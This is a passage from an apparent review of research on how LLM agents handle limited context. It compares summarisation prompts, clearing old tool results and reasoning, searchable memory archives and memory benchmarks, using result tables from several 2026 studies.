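| MiniMax-M3 | Full history | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw summary | 71.4 | 59.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | TRACE summary | 77.1 | 67.3 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Full history | 82.7 | 73.8 |
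| Kimi-K2.7-Code | OpenClaw summary | 46.1 | 33.3 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | TRACE summary | 84.5 | 79.2 |

The prompt was tuned only on MiniMax-M3, yet it raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's score by 38 points. Most of that model's loss from compaction was evidently avoidable at the same budget. With the prompt, it also did better than with the full history, but only by about six of 336 runs, which may be chance.

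The winning prompt includes a test for each fact: "will a later step read this and act differently?" This is close to the theory that a memory should preserve decisions, not descriptions. But much of the prompt is specific to AppWorld, such as where to find contact details, how to pass login tokens and which call ends a task. Some of the gain may come from these details, especially as agents with ordinary summaries often failed to end tasks they had finished. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that their score can miss mistakes that cause no error, such as a payment to the wrong person.

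A list of completed actions was again not enough. The summary prompt from Hermes, another open-source agent, requires a numbered list of these actions and includes a warning against repeating work. It did worse than OpenClaw's prompt on both models, with 65.2% for MiniMax-M3 and 37.8% for Kimi-K2.7-Code.

### Clearing old results

A harness can also clear old tool results while keeping the calls that produced them. The agent then has a record that it opened a file, but must reopen the file to see its contents. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with dropping text and with summarising it, in nearly 35,000 runs of three fairly small open models on two benchmarks. The runs covered 65 combinations of method, timing and amount removed. The table gives the percentage of 100 software issues that each model fixed, averaged over three attempts.

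| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 53.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| Drop the oldest text | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38.3 |
| Clear old results when the context fills | 53.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 |
| Clear old results after every step | 51.3 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Summarise everything | 42.0 | 52.7 | 28.3 |
| Clear old results, then summarise | 52.0 | 54.3 | 36.3 |

Clearing results let Qwen match its full-history score with 57% of the tokens, while a full summary used about as many tokens as clearing but lowered the score by 11 points. This is plausibly because clearing keeps an exact list of the agent's actions, and a coding agent can usually reread a file. Devstral fits this explanation less well, since it did slightly better when the harness dropped the oldest text completely. Clearing after every step lowered Devstral's score by 17 points.

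Keeping recent steps word for word helped all three models. With structured summaries, it raised success by 6.7 to 8.7 points compared with summarising everything. This supports Min and colleagues' view that recent actions and results help an agent keep track of its progress.

On the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 11 of the 12 main methods lowered Qwen's success by 5 to 13 points. Tool outputs there are larger, so the context fills more often. When the harness dropped old text, it did so about nine times per solved run, compared with fewer than two on the software issues. Some methods used a third of the tokens but took 20% to 80% longer, partly because they made extra calls and spent time writing summaries.

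Shorter contexts can even cost more. The study assumes that text the server has recently processed costs a tenth of the normal price, but a summary changes the text, so the server has to process it again at full price. For example, a prompt of 20,000 tokens, with 19,000 at the reduced price, costs as much as 2,900 new tokens. A rewritten prompt of 10,000 new tokens costs more than three times that, although savings on later calls may make up the difference.

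Agents also solved different tasks under methods with similar scores. Qwen reliably solved 53 issues with its full history and 52 when the harness cleared results and then summarised, but the second set added seven issues and dropped eight. Some of this difference is probably due to chance. Satish and colleagues counted an issue as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded, so an issue with a 50% chance of success per attempt would change status half the time between two sets of runs using the same method.

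Unlike RECAP, none of these rules considers whether the agent still needs a particular record.

### When old reasoning can go

An agent's written reasoning can take up much of its context. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted parts of it after each step but kept every action and result. They used a smaller model to estimate how predictable each paragraph was from the text before it. For each token, the uncertainty in bits is

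h = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while a 99% favourite with one alternative gives only 0.08 bits. The method averages this over each paragraph and removes the most predictable 80% of paragraphs, on the assumption that they contain the least new information.

On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and its input fell by 25.5%. The gain is small, but there was no sign of harm overall. Deleting all the old reasoning didn't necessarily shorten runs, because the agent sometimes had to work things out again.

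Deleting reasoning seems safest when the agent has written its conclusion somewhere else, such as in code or a file. When a conclusion existed only in the deleted reasoning, the agent later rederived it, did extra reasoning or made a new plan in 67.3% of cases. When the agent had already written the conclusion out, this fell to 36.2%. Timing could explain part of the difference, since an agent in the middle of a problem has more unwritten conclusions and more thinking left to do.

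Wang and colleagues also ran more direct tests from fixed points in a task. Clearing the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code did not change the final score, but deleting its latest reasoning before it had written that code lowered the score. Hiding a result that the agent had already seen made it fetch the same information again.

The agent with the unreliable test can therefore drop its reasoning about the timeout from context once a file records that a 30-second timeout failed and why. It should keep an untested suspicion about the database in context or write it in a note, because no code or test result contains it yet.

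### Archives that an agent can search

*MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Memex, a system that combines a short summary with an archive of exact text. When the agent compresses its context, it writes the summary and stores selected passages under names. The summary lists each name with a short description, and the agent can later retrieve any passage by name. In an example about a bug in a maths library, the agent replaces about 5,400 tokens of work with a 300-token summary that lists six names. It can use one of these names to retrieve the exact script that reproduces the bug.

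If the summary has at most τ tokens, and the agent opens at most B passages of at most L tokens each at any step, the working context satisfies

length ≤ τ + B × L

A 300-token summary and two 1,100-token passages take up 2,500 tokens, however long the run gets. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent using such a summary and passages can match the best agent with a full history, provided the summary always points to the few passages that matter. That condition is hard to meet in practice because the agent has to choose names and descriptions before it knows what it will need.

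They trained the agent by trial and error, with the reward

R = task success − context overflow − redundant calls − malformed calls

Each penalty is between 0 and 1. For example, if 5 of 20 calls repeat an earlier call when nothing has changed, the penalty for redundant calls is 0.25. Like ContextBudget, Memex shows the agent how full its context is at each step.

Training raised success on a modified version of the household simulation ALFWorld from 24.2% to 85.6%, and the peak working context fell from about 16,900 tokens to 9,600. The agent compressed its context about half as often and opened stored passages six or seven times per run instead of once. The researchers had hidden the list of valid actions, allowed the agent to look around only once, and cut every summary to 300 tokens so that it would have to retrieve place names from the archive.

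The result shows that an agent can learn to use an archive, but the trained agent was compared only with itself before training. Training also taught it to do household tasks, so an agent trained with ordinary summaries might have improved a lot too.

Other tests of external memory are less encouraging. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,496 questions about recorded agent runs, such as what state an object was in or why an action became possible. Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% correctly when it read the run directly. It scored lower with all 13 existing retrieval and memory systems for which they give full results. Those scores ranged from 12.3% to 46.1%, and MemoRAG had the highest.

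A separate test in a simulated grid world shows where information was lost. The researchers gave the model the exact steps needed to answer each question, then the memory system's stored version of those steps, and finally whatever evidence the memory system found itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case.

| Memory system | Original evidence | Stored version | System's own search |
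|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46 | 37 | 21 |
| Mem1 | 46 | 29 | 20 |
| AMem | 46 | 29 | 24 |
| MemoryBank | 46 | 27 | 26 |

MemoryBank lost most of its accuracy when it rewrote the evidence, while HippoRAG2 lost more when it searched. In the first column, the model had the right evidence and still got more than half of the questions wrong, so no memory system could have fixed those mistakes by finding better evidence.

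Zhao and colleagues designed a system that links states of the environment by cause and effect. It searches by similarity, checks whether the results are sufficient and, if not, follows the links or searches for keywords. It scored 57.2% on AMA-Bench, and removing either the links or the extra search tools lowered this to about 43% or 44%. Like DeMem, it did better than search by similarity alone. But AMA-Bench's questions are about finished runs, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether better answers lead to better actions.

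*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures actions. Its system combines a short progress record with fragments of the original observations. The record lists what the agent has done, what remains and what comes next. Before each action, a small model selects the fragments. It was trained on which evidence agents later used in successful runs. In a payment task, for example, the record might show that seven coworkers should each get $20, while the fragments supply their account names.

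Across three benchmarks and three models, average success was 75.7% with CarryOn, 62.4% with the full history and 69.0% with the best rival. On AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 79.8% of tasks with CarryOn, 43.5% with the full history and only 11.9% with plain retrieval. Retrieving relevant passages seems to be of limited use when an agent has lost track of its progress.

With the full history, though, Claude Sonnet 5 oddly did much worse on AppWorld than Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 65.5% of tasks. The full-history condition may therefore have had some problem unrelated to memory, which would exaggerate CarryOn's lead. By Li and colleagues' measure, Qwen also used an average of 1.6 times as many resources per solved AppWorld task with CarryOn as with the full history.

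If a harness assembles each prompt from separate parts, researchers can remove one kind of memory at a time. In an experiment with the card game Slay the Spire 2, every decision started from a fresh prompt with no transcript of earlier ones. The agent won 3 of 10 games without stored memory and 6 of 10 with a layer of strategic advice that appeared when relevant. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time, so the method is more useful than the result so far. Strategic advice can also help an agent that has forgotten nothing, unlike a record of the current game.

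### Restoring a record or changing the response to it

Chen and colleagues ran tests that allow a direct comparison between restoring information and changing how an agent uses it. They took 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped on the evaluation tasks, and showed both the untrained and the trained model the context with and without the record of the earlier call. The table gives the percentage of samples that repeated the call.

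| Model | Record deleted | Record present |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.3 | 16.5 |
| Trained on its own loops | 20.7 | 8.3 |

Restoring the record helped slightly more than training did, and the two together worked best. But training also made the model less likely to repeat a call when another try was reasonable, with the rate falling from 51.7% to 36.1% of samples.

Different mistakes therefore need different aids. An archive or a selector such as CarryOn supplies information, and is most useful when the agent needs an exact value or has to know whether it already tried something. A better summary prompt also supplies information, but its main benefit may be helping the agent judge its progress and decide when to stop. DeLoop's training mostly changes how the agent uses its context, so it can reduce repeats of calls that are still in that context. Memex needs both an archive and training,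 because the agent must learn to open the archive before it can benefit from it.

Clearing old results and reasoning instead removes text that might distract the agent or that it might copy. This is reasonably safe when the agent can look up the facts again or has already written down its conclusions.

None of these comparisons measured premature commitment. An archive could help an agent that has kept a conclusion but lost the evidence for it, because the agent could go back and check. It would help much less if the agent ignores a log line in its context that contradicts the conclusion. For that mistake, a check on conclusions, like the one in DeepRewind, is more promising than a larger memory.
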